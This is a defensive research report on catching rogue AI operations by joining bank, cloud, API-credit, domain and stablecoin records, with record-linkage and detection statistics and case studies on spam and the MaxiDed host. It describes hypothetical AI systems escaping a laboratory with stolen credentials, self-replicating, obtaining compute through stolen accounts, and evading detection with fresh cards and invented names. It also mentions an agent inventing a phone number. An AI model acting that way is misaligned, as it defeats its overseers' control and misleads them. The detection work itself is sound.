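# Combining payment records with compute, cloud and domain purchases to detect rogue AI operations

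## What a rogue AI operation would buy, and who keeps the records

A rogue AI operation is an AI system that acts outside the control of its developer or operator and obtains resources to keep running. Such a system would need processors, accounts with internet companies and probably a web domain or two. It would also need money, unless it stole everything. Every purchase leaves a record, but different companies hold these records. A bank has the payment, a cloud provider (a company that rents out computing power over the internet) has the usage, and a domain registrar has the name and address the buyer entered. Joining records means linking different companies' entries for the same operation. This might expose an operation that looks ordinary to each company on its own, but it is unsettled whether it would work and whether anyone may lawfully do it. Nobody has reported catching a rogue AI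 operation through its purchases, so the evidence has to come from cases in which investigators combined, or could have combined, payment data with infrastructure data.

The worry goes back to METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and was formerly called ARC Evals. According to *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), METR proposed in July 2023 to study "autonomous replication and adaptation", meaning whether an agent (an AI system that carries out long tasks by itself) could acquire resources, copy itself and cope with the obstacles it met. In that framework, the agent earns money, for example by freelance work or cybercrime, and spends it on more computing power. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites METR's 2024 work on the subject for the claim that replication would let AI systems operate beyond human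 oversight. It also argues that copies that earn money more efficiently, or evade detection better, would crowd out the others.

Researchers disagree about how close such an operation is. In *Signals in the Noise*, a June study for the research organisation Arcadia Impact, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) judged that current systems had not fully shown the required abilities but were quickly getting closer. A month earlier, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reported tests in which freely downloadable models copied themselves from machine to machine, in one run across four machines on three continents. The same paper acknowledges that an AI acting on its own initiative faces barriers that one deliberately deployed by a person does not.

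### What it needs

A rogue AI operation can run its own copy of a model, which requires GPUs (the chips on which AI models run), or it can pay an AI company to run the model and send requests through the company's programming interface, or API. This choice determines who has the records. In METR's original framework, an agent built on OpenAI's API was enough; the framework did not assume that an AI had to steal its own model files. Bollinger and colleagues point out that an operation using an API needs only a consumer laptop and an internet connection, because the heavy computing happens on someone else's machines.

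Besides the model, the agent has smaller needs. Its software and the database that stores its memory between tasks have to run somewhere, usually on rented servers. If it sells services or runs a website, it needs a domain name and hosting. It also needs a bank account, a card or a cryptocurrency wallet.

This applies to only some kinds of lost control. Bollinger and colleagues distinguish an agent that escapes its developer and gathers resources for itself from one that an institution has deployed and that gradually exceeds its instructions. The institution pays the deployed agent's bills, so outside purchase records show little unless the agent starts acquiring things elsewhere. It then begins to leave the same traces as an escaped agent.

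### The record streams

A record stream is one kind of record kept by one kind of holder. Six of them matter here.

**GPU sales.** Manufacturers sell most data-centre GPUs through server makers, distributors and resellers, so a middleman usually holds the order and invoice. These records give the buyer's name, delivery address, chip model, quantity and price, and often serial numbers. Export sales may also include a statement about the end user. An invoice does not show who switched the chips on after delivery, what ran on them, or whether the buyer resold them.

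**Cloud accounts.** The cloud provider has the customer's name, email address, payment method and login IP addresses, along with detailed records of usage (machine type, region, hours, storage and network traffic). These records describe the physical side of an operation better than any other stream. But providers don't normally inspect what their customers compute, and the experts Bollinger and colleagues interviewed thought a rogue agent's usage would be hard to distinguish from legitimate automated traffic. The provider can also see that the payment cleared, but not where the money came from.

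The identity fields are less reliable than the usage fields because the customer fills them in. Bollinger and colleagues describe the CRUX project, in which researchers from Princeton, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere had an agent build and publish an iPhone app. The agent made up a phone number instead of asking its operators for the right one, and the researchers noticed only when they read the logs afterwards.

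**API credits** are prepaid or billed use of an AI company's model through its programming interface. The company logs the account, the model, the time of each request and the number of tokens (the word fragments in which it measures text). It may also keep the requests and answers, which makes this the only stream of records that can show what the AI was working on. However, some AI companies let enterprise customers switch off content logging, and access is available under a pseudonym. Even so, one cybersecurity director told Bollinger and colleagues that monitoring traffic to the few providers that run the most capable models was the most reliable detection method available. Legitimate developers now send so much of this traffic that high volume alone is weak evidence of a rogue operation.

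**Domains and hosting.** A registrar records the registrant's name and contact details, the registration and expiry dates, the payment, and the name servers that direct visitors to the right machine. The hosting company keeps its own customer account records and server logs. Anyone can look up a domain's dates and name servers, and public logs list the encryption certificates that websites use. Registrars mostly withhold personal details from the public lookup, and the details they hold may be false. A domain record doesn't show what the site's computing costs or which other companies supply it.

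A bank or card issuer records the merchant's name, a code for the merchant's line of business, the amount, the date and the account. It has also verified the customer's identity through a know-your-customer (KYC) check, and it can trace where the money came from because it records incoming transfers too. It generally has no record of what was bought. Some corporate cards pass on an itemised list of purchases, but an ordinary card payment to a large cloud provider doesn't show whether it paid for photo storage or GPUs.

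**Stablecoin payments.** A stablecoin is a cryptocurrency token meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. The blockchain, a public ledger, records each payment's sending address, receiving address, amount and time, but not the parties' names or what was bought. The exchange where an address's owner bought the tokens with ordinary money is the party most likely to know who the owner is. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) argues that an AI that can get cryptocurrency can in practice get resources, because cryptocurrency buys goods and services so easily. Software agents can already pay in stablecoins by themselves.

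Suppose an operation rents one server with eight GPUs and leaves it running all month. The bank records a single payment of about $16,000 to a cloud company, with the date, but cannot tell whether the customer was hosting an online shop or running a large AI model. The provider knows that eight GPUs in one region were never idle, but not whether the customer paid out of client fees or out of a string of small transfers from strangers.

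### The size of the bill

Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a very active agent might produce 5 million tokens of output a day, which would cost about $75, or about $2,250 a month. The real bill would be higher, because AI companies also charge for the text a model reads, and an agent rereads a lot of text.

Running a large model of one's own costs more. The cybersecurity director put the minimum for a frontier-level system at eight to sixteen GPUs, or seventy-two or more for designs that split the work among many specialised sub-networks. For the H100, an older but still common Nvidia chip, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gave a mid-October transaction index of $2.74 per GPU-hour and a median advertised price of $3.53. At those rates, eight H100s cost between $16,000 and $20,600 for an average month of 730 hours. EconoTimes' *B200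 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the newer B200 at $9.52 an hour on November 28, or about $55,600 a month for eight. These figures are rough, because the series measure slightly different things and The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden glut.

For scale, suppose a software company has ten employees and spends $10,000 a month on each in pay and benefits. The $10,000 is a round number chosen for illustration.

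| Set-up | Monthly cost | Share of a $100,000 payroll |
|---|---|---|
| API agent, 5 million output tokens a day | $2,250 | 2% |
| One rented H100 | $2,000 to $2,600 | 2 to 3% |
| Eight rented H100s | $16,000 to $20,600 | 16 to 21% |
| Eight rented B200s | $55,600 | 56% |
| Seventy-two rented B200s | $500,000 | 500% |

The API bill would not stand out among such a company's other software subscriptions. An eight-GPU server is a large purchase, but it would be much less unusual for a company that builds AI products than for a florist. The amount by itself is therefore a poor sign, and a bank would learn more from whether the bill fits the business. To judge that, it would want to know what the customer rented, which its records don't show.

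The minimum bill depends on how small a useful model can be. A software engineer interviewed by Bollinger and colleagues called models on consumer hardware costing under $5,000 "really not that smart", and expected rising hardware prices to push capable AI further towards the big providers. The replication tests of May 2026 suggest that a small model can be capable enough. The model that crossed three continents has 27 billion parameters, the numbers that make up a trained model. At the usual two bytes each, they take up about 54 gigabytes, which fits on a single H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. This setup, shown in the second row of the table, costs about as much as the API agent.

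An operation's costs can also fall while it is under way. Partway through the CRUX app project, which cost about $1,000 in total, the agent reorganised its own work without being asked and cut its running costs by a factor of ten. Such changes would be hard to catch with a fixed spending threshold. The record of automatic alarms in computer security is not very encouraging either. A security engineer told Bollinger and colleagues about years of attempts to flag anomalous server and browser behaviour, saying "we never really succeeded at that".

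### Routes with and without a receipt

All of this assumes that the operation pays. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, a March 2026 report by Ee, Rosen and colleagues from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), examines AI systems that could run cyber campaigns for weeks without human direction, including systems whose operators have lost control of them. The ways it lists that such a system might get computing power include theft as well as purchase. The table compares these routes with the record streams.

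| Route to computing power | Purchase record? | Who would hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly rental from a large cloud provider | Yes | Cloud provider; bank or card issuer |
| Rental on a decentralised marketplace for cryptocurrency | Yes, but no bank need be involved | Marketplace; public ledger |
| Capacity reserved for months ahead | Yes, with company and credit checks | Cloud provider; bank |
| GPUs bought at retail or second-hand | Usually | Shop or sales platform; bank |
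| Data-centre GPUs ordered through a reseller | Yes | Reseller; server maker; bank |
| A legitimate customer's stolen cloud or API account | No, though the victim's bill grows | Cloud provider or AI company; victim |
| Hijacked computers belonging to other people | No | Nobody |

Ee and colleagues think hourly cloud rental and stolen cloud accounts are likely to be the easiest routes. Rental leaves records in at least two streams. An operation that uses a stolen account buys nothing, so the only sign is unusual usage on an account whose real owner has passed every check. Joining payment and usage records would then lead to the victim. It could still help if the victim's bank and cloud provider both saw an unusually high bill, but the provider would probably see the increase first and would not need the bank. Bollinger and colleagues have the same reservation about their own $75 estimate,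 and warn against assuming that an agent would pay through legitimate channels.

Buying hardware leaves more traces than renting it, because chips need a delivery address, a building, electricity and people to install them. Ee and colleagues also consider it among the hardest routes, since it takes capital up front and each person involved may grow suspicious. The cryptocurrency marketplaces have fewer requirements, but at the time of the report they offered far less computing power than the big cloud companies. In the most recent tests that Ee and colleagues cite, from 2025, agents could operate a cloud provider's interface and start machines but failed the know-your-customer (KYC) identity checks. Models have improved a great deal since then.

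Income leaves records too. Ee and colleagues list paid work, trading and donations as the legitimate sources, and theft, fraud and extortion among the criminal ones. To receive money through the ordinary banking system, an agent needs an account in the name of a person or company, which in most cases means a human is involved. Incoming payments may therefore reveal more than outgoing ones, which look like ordinary cloud bills.

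A rogue AI may also operate for some time before it buys anything. In the escape scenario that Bollinger and colleagues imagine, an agent inside an AI laboratory first obtains extra computing power through internal requests that look legitimate, then copies itself to outside servers with stolen credentials, and only afterwards pays for more computing power from cryptocurrency accounts. An investigator with every purchase record would find nothing until that last stage, when several copies were already running.

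### Who can see the traces

Records kept outside an AI system matter because the system itself is becoming harder to monitor. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening. Some are weakening faster than the institute had expected, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

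The public cannot access most of these outside records. Bollinger and colleagues sort the traces of autonomous agents into three tiers by the access they require. Open traces, such as code repositories and databases of AI incidents, are available to any analyst with ordinary tools. Semi-open traces require access to a platform or a network. Closed traces require internal access, legal process or physical presence at the machine, and are the most detailed. By this scheme, nearly everything in the six streams is closed except the public part of a domain registration and the stablecoin ledger. One of the interviewees warned that analysts tend to overestimate what a ledger reveals about any particular agent. Another thought it "deeply unlikely" that companies would share data for AI safety voluntarily and saw regulation as the only realistic way to get it.

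Even an investigator with access would have little to compare the records with. Bollinger and colleagues found the literature on agents' financial abilities thin, and they name the financial traces of autonomous agents as one of four areas that need dedicated research. Breaking into other people's machines, misusing computing power an organisation has already allocated and paying under a pseudonym would each leave a different pattern. Bollinger and colleagues see no basis for a system that tracks how a rogue agent acquires resources until researchers establish which of those patterns can be detected, and how.

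## How records are joined, and when joining them helps

A bank and a cloud provider don't use the same customer numbers, so someone has to work out which cloud account belongs to which bank customer before checking whether the combined record looks suspicious. Both steps can go wrong, and even a good test for suspicious combined records can't detect an operation whose records nobody linked.

Research on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks gives a reason to try joining records anyway. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), writing for IAPS, observe that attackers already spread the steps of an attack over several models and systems, and expect that if this continues, no single point of observation will collect enough data for robust detection. Purchases spread over several companies pose much the same problem.

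### Linking two records

Statisticians use the term record linkage for deciding whether two records refer to the same person or operation. The standard model comes from *Theory for Record Linkage* (Fellegi and Sunter, 1969), which described how a statistical office could merge two large files by computer.

A linkage program takes one record from each file and compares them field by field. For each field, m is the chance that the values agree when the records belong together, and u is the chance that they agree by coincidence when the records don't. Agreement on the field has a weight of log2(m/u) bits, and each bit doubles the odds that the records match. The program adds up the weights, links pairs whose total is above an upper threshold, rejects those below a lower threshold, and leaves the rest for a clerk to review. Fellegi and Sunter proved that, for any chosen rates of false links and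 missed links, no other rule leaves the clerk with fewer pairs.

Suppose the bank's customer and a cloud account show the same payment card. Many people have more than one card, so true matches may agree on the card only half the time (m = 0.5). Perhaps one in a million unrelated pairs shares a card (u = 0.000001). The weight is log2(m/u) = log2(500,000), or about 19 bits. A shared country is much weaker evidence, because a fifth of unrelated pairs might agree on it.

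| Field | m | u | Weight if it agrees | Weight if it differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment card | 0.5 | 0.000001 | +18.9 bits | −1.0 bit |
| Country | 0.95 | 0.2 | +2.2 bits | −4.0 bits |

The last column uses log2((1−m)/(1−u)), the formula for disagreements in the Arizona Department of Health Services' *IWeb Administrator Guide*, a manual for the state's immunisation register. A different card lowers a pair's score by only one bit, since many honest customers have several cards, while a different country lowers it by four. Fellegi and Sunter's model also gives more weight to matches on rare values, so two records that both list Iceland would gain more than two that both list the United States.

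Matching on both card and country provides 21 bits of evidence, which isn't enough to identify one customer among ten million cloud accounts. Splink's *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide to linkage software from the UK Ministry of Justice, includes a term for the starting odds. If just one of the ten million accounts belongs to the bank's customer, a pair picked at random starts at about −23 bits. Adding the 21 bits brings the total to −2, or a 19% chance of a match. Counting the accounts gives about the same result. Among ten million wrong accounts, about ten show the same card by coincidence and two of those also show the same country, while the right account shows both only about half the time. If the company name also matches, and names agree for 70% of true matches and one in a thousand other pairs, the chance rises above 99%.

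A card match is weaker evidence if the cloud provider has kept only the last four digits. Those digits match for unrelated customers once in ten thousand times, and a match provides 12 bits of evidence instead of 19.

Adding weights assumes that the fields agree or disagree independently, both among true matches and among non-matches. Card and country are not independent. Two strangers' accounts that show the same card will nearly always show the same country, so the country adds almost nothing once the card has agreed, and the 19% drops to about 5%. Fellegi and Sunter believed that linkage would still work without independence if the files held enough identifying information, but they warned that the weights would no longer translate into probabilities. That is a serious problem for an investigator who has to justify freezing an account.

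Two files of 100,000 records each make ten billion pairs. To reduce that number, linkage programs use "blocking", which means they compare only records that already agree on something, such as the sound of a surname. Blocking misses any true match whose two records fall into different blocks. A team that blocked on card numbers would miss every operation that used one card for its servers and another for its domains.

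In ordinary files, m mostly measures data quality, since people mistype their names and move house. But a rogue AI operation chooses what to enter, and if it opens each account with a new card and an invented name, m falls towards zero for both fields. An AI may invent details even when it isn't trying to hide. The CRUX agent that made up a phone number was only trying to publish an app.

### Why a second stream should help

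The argument that more records help, provided they are linked correctly, goes back to Neyman and Pearson's 1933 paper, *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. A test can wrongly flag a legitimate customer or miss a rogue one. Neyman and Pearson fixed the rate of false alarms and asked which rule with that rate catches the most rogue customers.

The best rule ranks every possible observation by its likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more often it appears in rogue operations than in legitimate ones, and flags everything above a cutoff set by how many false alarms the investigator will accept. This rule catches at least as many rogue operations as any other rule with the same false-alarm rate. The cases flagged only by the likelihood rule all have ratios above the cutoff, while those flagged only by the other rule all have ratios at or below it. Both groups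 contain equally many legitimate customers because the false-alarm rates are equal, so the first group must contain at least as many rogue ones.

The best test on two streams is at least as powerful as the best test on one at the same false-alarm rate, because an investigator with both cloud and payment records can always ignore the payments and apply the best cloud-only rule. *The Disagreement Dividend* (2023) restates a stronger version by Blackwell and Girshick, that one source is more informative than another exactly when its best test is at least as powerful at every false-alarm rate.

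This guarantee applies to the best test, which an investigator may not be able to find or use. The proof requires knowing how probable the records are for both legitimate customers and rogue operations. A company can estimate the probabilities for legitimate customers from its own files, but with no confirmed rogue operation to study, it can only guess the others. Neyman and Pearson also showed that the best test against one alternative may not be the best against another, so a rule tuned to an operation that rents GPUs could do badly against one that buys API credits.

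*Beyond Blackwell* (2026) finds that the usual guarantee can fail when the decision-maker may use only rules that satisfy "equalized odds", meaning that hit rates and false-alarm rates are the same for every protected group. A bank under this requirement couldn't assume that an extra record would improve its decisions.

### Ten rogue accounts in ten million

A worked example shows how much depends on these conditions. All of its numbers are invented. Ten million accounts include ten that belong to rogue AI operations, and each of three record streams produces a yes-or-no flag:

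| Flag | Share of rogue accounts flagged | Share of legitimate accounts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud usage | 60% | 1% |
| Payments | 50% | 1% |
| Domains | 40% | 2% |

The cloud flag alone finds six of the ten rogue accounts, but it flags one per cent of the ten million accounts, or 100,000, so an investigator would go through nearly 17,000 accounts for each rogue one.

If an alert requires all three flags, and the flags are independent, the expected catch is 10 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 1.2 rogue accounts. The expected number of legitimate accounts that trip all three is 10 million × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.02, or 20. A small team could check the total of about 21 alerts by hand, but the rule would miss nearly nine of the ten rogue operations.

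But the flags are unlikely to be independent. A new AI company rents many GPUs, has a young bank account filled by a few large transfers, and registers several domains in its first month, so it trips all three flags just because it is new. Suppose that 20% of the legitimate accounts with a cloud flag also have a payment flag, and that half of those have a domain flag. Then 20,000 legitimate accounts trip both the cloud and payment flags, and 10,000 trip all three. Requiring all three flags gives the investigator about 10,000 alerts, of which 1.2 are for rogue accounts. Each alert is only twice as likely to be for a rogue account as an alert from the cloud flag alone, compared with more than 900 times as likely if the flags were independent. Requiring all three also catches only a fifth as many rogue operations as the cloud flag alone.

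In this version, requiring the domain flag even lowers the share of alerts that are rogue accounts. Cloud and payment flags together give three rogue accounts among 20,000 alerts, or one in 6,700. Requiring the domain flag as well makes it one in 8,300, because half of the legitimate accounts with cloud and payment flags also have a domain flag, against 40% of the rogue ones. Among these accounts, a domain flag is therefore weak evidence of innocence. This doesn't contradict Neyman and Pearson, since the best test would count the domain flag slightly in the customer's favour rather than require it.

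The rogue accounts' flags may also be correlated. The expected catch of 1.2 was calculated as if they weren't, but given the rates in the table, it could be anywhere from zero to four.

An investigator may know how good each flag is but not how the flags are correlated. For this situation, *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin, 2021) identifies the strategy with the best guaranteed result under the worst possible correlation. In its example, a treatment helps Covid patients and harms flu patients, and the signs are cough and fever. Treating everyone with a cough guarantees an average value of 8.5, treating based on fever guarantees 6.5, and no rule that combines the two signs guarantees more than 8.5. The paper proves that using the best single source and ignoring the rest gives the best guarantee whenever there are two possible states and two possible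 actions. Here the states are "rogue" and "legitimate" and the actions are "investigate" and "leave alone", so on the invented numbers the cautious choice would be to use the cloud flag by itself.

That advice is probably too pessimistic for this problem. Nearly all accounts are legitimate, so joining a sample of them would show fairly well how the flags coincide among honest customers. Only how they coincide among rogue operations would remain unknown. The result also changes when there are more than two actions. When de Oliveira and colleagues add a second treatment, designed for flu, they get the best guarantee by using the cough to decide on one treatment and the fever to decide on the other. An investigator might likewise use the cloud record to decide whether to inspect a machine and the payment record to decide whether to trace the money, without combining the two into a single verdict.

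### Adding up scores

The strictest way to combine flags is to require all of them, and the loosest is to accept any one. If the flags were independent, accepting any one would catch 8.8 of the ten rogue accounts here but raise some 395,000 alerts. *IR-UWB Detection and Fusion Strategies using Multiple Detector Types* (2015) describes the same trade-off for radio-pulse detectors and notes that neither rule minimises the total number of errors. A weighted count minimises that total if the detectors are independent.

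The weighted count is called the Chair–Varshney rule, and it uses the same arithmetic as record linkage. A flag that is up adds the logarithm of its likelihood ratio to the total, and a flag that is down subtracts from the total. In the example, the cloud flag adds 5.9 bits when up and subtracts 1.3 when down, the payment flag adds 5.6 or subtracts 1.0, and the domain flag adds 4.3 or subtracts 0.7. With a cutoff of 8 bits, any two flags are enough. The table compares the rules, first with independent flags and then with the start-ups that trip them together.

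| Rule | Rogue accounts caught | Alerts if independent | Alerts with correlated start-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud flag alone | 6 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Score above 8 bits (any two flags) | 5 | 5,000 | at least 20,000 |
| Cloud and payment flags | 3 | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| All three flags | 1.2 | 21 | 10,000 |

If the flags are independent, the 8-bit cutoff looks like the most useful compromise. It misses one of the six operations that the cloud flag finds but removes 95% of the alerts. An investigator with fewer staff can raise the cutoff, which at about 11 bits is the same as requiring every flag.

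Scoring also handles missing records better than the all-flags rule does. Fellegi and Sunter give a missing name a weight of zero, and a missing flag can be treated the same way. An account with cloud and payment flags but no traceable domain then still scores 11.6 bits and passes, though it could never pass the all-flags rule. Suppose investigators can link only 30% of rogue operations across the streams, and have no more than one record for each of the others. The all-flags rule then catches an expected 0.36 operations instead of 1.2, with about a 31% chance of catching at least one of the ten. The 8-bit score catches an expected 1.5. Both catch far fewer than the six that the cloud provider finds without any join, though the provider needs 100,000 alerts to find them.

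Correlation between flags distorts a score as much as it distorts any other rule. *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to combine reports from many sensors, states that the Chair–Varshney rule is optimal only when the reports are independent under each hypothesis and their error rates are known. An analyst who ignored the start-ups would give an account with all three flags a score of 15.9 bits. The correct score is 6.9 bits, because 12% of rogue accounts and 0.1% of legitimate ones have all three. That is only one bit more than the score for the cloud flag alone, and the mistaken score overstates the evidence 500-fold.

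Yes-or-no flags also discard information, so a centre that receives graded scores generally detects more, as Abdelkader and colleagues point out. An account just under a bank's threshold, for example, is reported as "no", the same as an account with nothing odd about it. Sending full scores uses more of a wireless sensor's bandwidth and battery life, and it would require banks and cloud providers to disclose more about their customers, most of whom have done nothing wrong. Sending a few grades instead of a full score is a possible compromise in both cases.

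### Work split across accounts

The most developed proposal for joining cloud records is meant to detect a different offence, called "compute structuring". This means splitting a large AI training run into pieces so that each stays below a reporting threshold, much as money launderers split cash deposits. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026), a paper at the AAAI conference, proposes a two-stage detection method.

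In the first stage, a provider classifies each job by three measurements: total computing operations, operations per second, and traffic between machines. A job counts as training if it exceeds all three thresholds, as potentially training if it exceeds only some, and as something else if it exceeds none. Seferis and Fist suggest a low threshold for total operations, 10²⁴, so that the pieces of a split training run still exceed it. That is a hundredth of the 10²⁶ operations at which a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report.

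The second stage adds one customer's suspicious jobs back together. For each time window containing such jobs, the algorithm sums those that ran one after another, sums the parallel jobs that exchanged large amounts of data, and then combines the two. If any total passes the legal threshold, or the combined speed is high enough to train a frontier model within three or four years, an inspector reviews the jobs.

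Seferis and Fist conclude that detection is probably feasible, but they argue this case by case and do not test it on data. They reason that disguising a job can only add activity, so the necessary computation stays visible. Cutting a job into consecutive pieces doesn't change the total computation. Pieces that run in parallel have to exchange updates, and even a thousandfold reduction in that traffic would leave a noticeable amount at frontier scale. Seferis and Fist concede that detection could fail if developers learn to train parts of a model almost independently and combine them at the end, because there may be too little traffic to connect the pieces. Small experiments have already done something like this.

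The larger difficulty in detecting a rogue AI operation is that the second algorithm starts from a customer identifier, so it works only if somebody has already linked the customer's accounts. For this, Seferis and Fist rely on identity checks and on providers sharing identifiers with each other or with a regulator, which they say happens only partially. An operation with five accounts in five names would appear as five small customers.

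It would also be too small to notice, because at about 10¹⁵ operations per second for each H100, an eight-GPU server running continuously at full speed would need around four years to reach even the lower threshold of 10²⁴. The thresholds suit frontier training, which so few companies can afford that false alarms cause little trouble. Seferis and Fist accept extra false alarms for that reason. Among ten million ordinary cloud accounts, the same tolerance produces the 100,000 alerts in the worked example.

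### Anomalies and known patterns

Nobody knows what rogue purchases look like, so the obvious fallback is anomaly detection, which learns what normal customers do and flags whatever departs from it. The experts Bollinger and colleagues interviewed disagreed about this approach. A security engineer said the field had "never really succeeded" at it and had found that signatures of known threats, written and maintained by people, worked better.

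Other interviewees still favoured anomaly detection. An AI safety researcher called it the best available approach to threats that nobody has seen before, but acknowledged that a sufficiently advanced system could blend into normal activity. The two positions are compatible. A signature needs past cases, and there are none for rogue AI. Anomaly detection can start without them, but it measures only how rare a pattern is among legitimate customers. It leaves out the other half of the likelihood ratio, which is how common the pattern is among rogue AI operations. Neyman and Pearson discussed this problem using clusters of stars, and argued that the improbability of a cluster arising by chance does not by itself show that something else produced it. Similarly, a florist who suddenly rents eight GPUs is very unusual, but may be renting them for a relative's start-up.

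The interviews suggest some possible signatures. A machine learning engineer said that agents may keep choosing the same kinds of domain name and the same default cloud providers, and proposed collecting such habits in a shared library. Registrars and cloud providers already record these details. But another interviewee noted that agents increasingly write their own infrastructure for each deployment, which would leave few repeated habits for a library to match. Timing is even less promising. All three experts asked about round-the-clock activity doubted that it was a reliable sign of an agent, since an agent can operate only during office hours.

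Better data may be slow to arrive. One cybersecurity practitioner told Bollinger and colleagues that security teams don't record whether an attack involved AI, because that makes no difference to stopping the attack. Fraud and spam researchers, by contrast, have known offenders to test against, and some studies have measured what joining payment records with domain and hosting data adds.

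## Studies that joined payments with domains, hosting and advertisements

Criminals who sell online need domains, servers and a way to get paid, so they leave several of the same kinds of records that a rogue AI operation would. Researchers have joined such records to study spam, a broker that rented servers to criminals, and sex advertisements. Only the advertising study used the joined records to find previously unidentified operators. In the other two studies, the offenders were already visible, and the joined records showed how their business worked.

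### From a spam email to a bank

In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues studied which services behind spam would be hardest for spammers to replace. From August to October 2010 they gathered nearly a billion web links from spam, partly from anti-spam companies and partly from botnets (networks of hijacked computers) that they ran in a controlled environment. Their software looked up the domains behind the links, noted the registrar and the servers, and opened the pages in a browser. It grouped pages with similar code, and the researchers kept the groups that sold medicines, fake luxury goods or pirated software. That left about 69,000 domains belonging to 45 "affiliate programmes", the businesses that run the shops, collect the money and pay spammers a commission.

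None of these records showed which bank took the money, so the researchers attempted 120 purchases, of which 76 were authorised and 56 settled. They used a different prepaid Visa card for each order, and the card issuer gave them its authorisation and settlement records, which identify the seller's bank.

In one of their examples, a single sale involved six countries. On 27 October a botnet sent an email advertising a shop that sold Viagra. A Russian registrar had registered the shop's domain nine days earlier. The shop's name server was in China, its web server in Brazil and its payment page in Turkey. The customer's money went to a bank in Azerbaijan, and the parcel came from India.

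The researchers then worked out how much of the spam depended on each supplier:

| Layer | Largest supplier's share of spam | Cost of a replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Domain registrar | Almost 40% (NauNet, Russia) | Under $1 per domain in bulk |
| Web hosting | Just over 10% (Evolva Telecom, Romania) | From $30 a month at a host that ignores complaints |
| Seller's bank | Over 60% (Azerigazbank, Azerbaijan) | Set-up fees and several days or weeks of checks |

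Three banks served programmes responsible for more than 95% of the spam. Levchenko and colleagues weighted each programme by the amount of spam that advertised it. They had no sales figures, though the 95% is often taken as a share of sales. They couldn't buy from every shop, so they assumed that all of a programme's shops used the same bank. Their purchases supported this, with two exceptions.

The registrars were fairly concentrated too, and someone with only the domain records might have picked NauNet as the best target. But the banks were harder to replace. The researchers kept placing orders over the next four months, and only one new bank joined the list, although many programmes changed banks. Three large programmes had moved to it from Azerigazbank around the same day in January. The paper proposes that American card issuers refuse certain kinds of payment to the banks on such a list.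 A few test purchases could keep the list current, probably faster than spammers could open new accounts.

The join corrected the count of spam operations but didn't uncover any, because they were already known from the spam. The receipts showed that many shops with different names and products shared a bank, an order-number format and email templates, which their owners hadn't thought to vary. This confirmed that the shops belonged to one programme, ZedCash.

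An agency with spam to start from and a cooperative card issuer could repeat all this without a subpoena, though some of its orders might fail. Almost half of the researchers' failed orders were with ZedCash, and they suspect they had ordered so much that they looked like fraudsters.

### Servers that looked like anyone else's

The broker was MaxiDed, a "bulletproof" host, or a company that knowingly rents out servers for abuse. Dutch and Thai police shut it down in May 2018 and seized its database. *Platforms in Everything* (Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues, 2019), a study by academics and Dutch police officers, analysed seven years of MaxiDed's records, including 66,886 orders and 64,602 financial transactions.

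Outsiders could already detect such hosts, and *CyberBunker 2.0* (2021), a study of another bulletproof host, describes how their methods changed. Early bulletproof hosts had their own blocks of internet addresses, so outsiders could identify them by the abuse coming from a block. Later hosts rented from legitimate hosting companies, and researchers looked for them in past domain lookups and in WHOIS, the public register of who holds which addresses. The later method depended on a legitimate company recording in WHOIS that it had passed some of its addresses to a reseller.

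Noroozian and colleagues took the addresses of rented servers from MaxiDed's seized records and looked up which company held each address at the time. The servers came from 394 hosting companies. MaxiDed had no network of its own, and it rented hardly any of the abuse-friendly servers itself. Fourteen outside merchants found servers at legitimate hosting companies, often by copying retail offers from their websites, and resold them through MaxiDed for a 20% fee. Customers didn't know that the merchants existed.

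The researchers checked ten servers at each of 22 reputable companies. WHOIS showed no reseller for 76% of the servers, and none of the remaining entries mentioned MaxiDed. The blacklist that flagged the most MaxiDed addresses in 2017 listed only 40 of 906, though some of the unlisted addresses may have been used innocently.

Prices would not have identified the servers either. The median dedicated server cost $146 a month if abuse was allowed and $95 if it wasn't, a difference that extra memory could easily explain. Rental length was a somewhat better signal. Customers whose packages allowed the riskiest activity, sending traffic under a false address, typically paid for 31 days at a time, compared with 91 days for ordinary servers. They had to pay in advance, and a short lease limited what they lost if the hosting company cut them off. However, many honest customers also pay by the month.

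Joining orders with payments showed that two merchants supplied 89% of the abuse-friendly offers and made 70% of the sales. The paper's discussion puts their share of sales at 94%, but its detailed analysis gives that figure for five merchants together. The joined records also showed a customer account that kept renting servers but never paid its invoices, running up a debt of $399,123. Payment records alone would have missed this account. It belonged to MaxiDed's own operators, who used it for DepFile, a file-sharing service that was a major hub for child sexual abuse material. DepFile made about $4.4 million in profit, compared with about $281,000 for MaxiDed before staff and office costs.

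The study explained an operation that was already known. MaxiDed advertised on the open web, and a wiretap had been running on its customer-management server for more than two years before the seizure. The merchants were a discovery, but Noroozian and colleagues think finding them most likely required inside records, which an agency wouldn't normally have before a raid.

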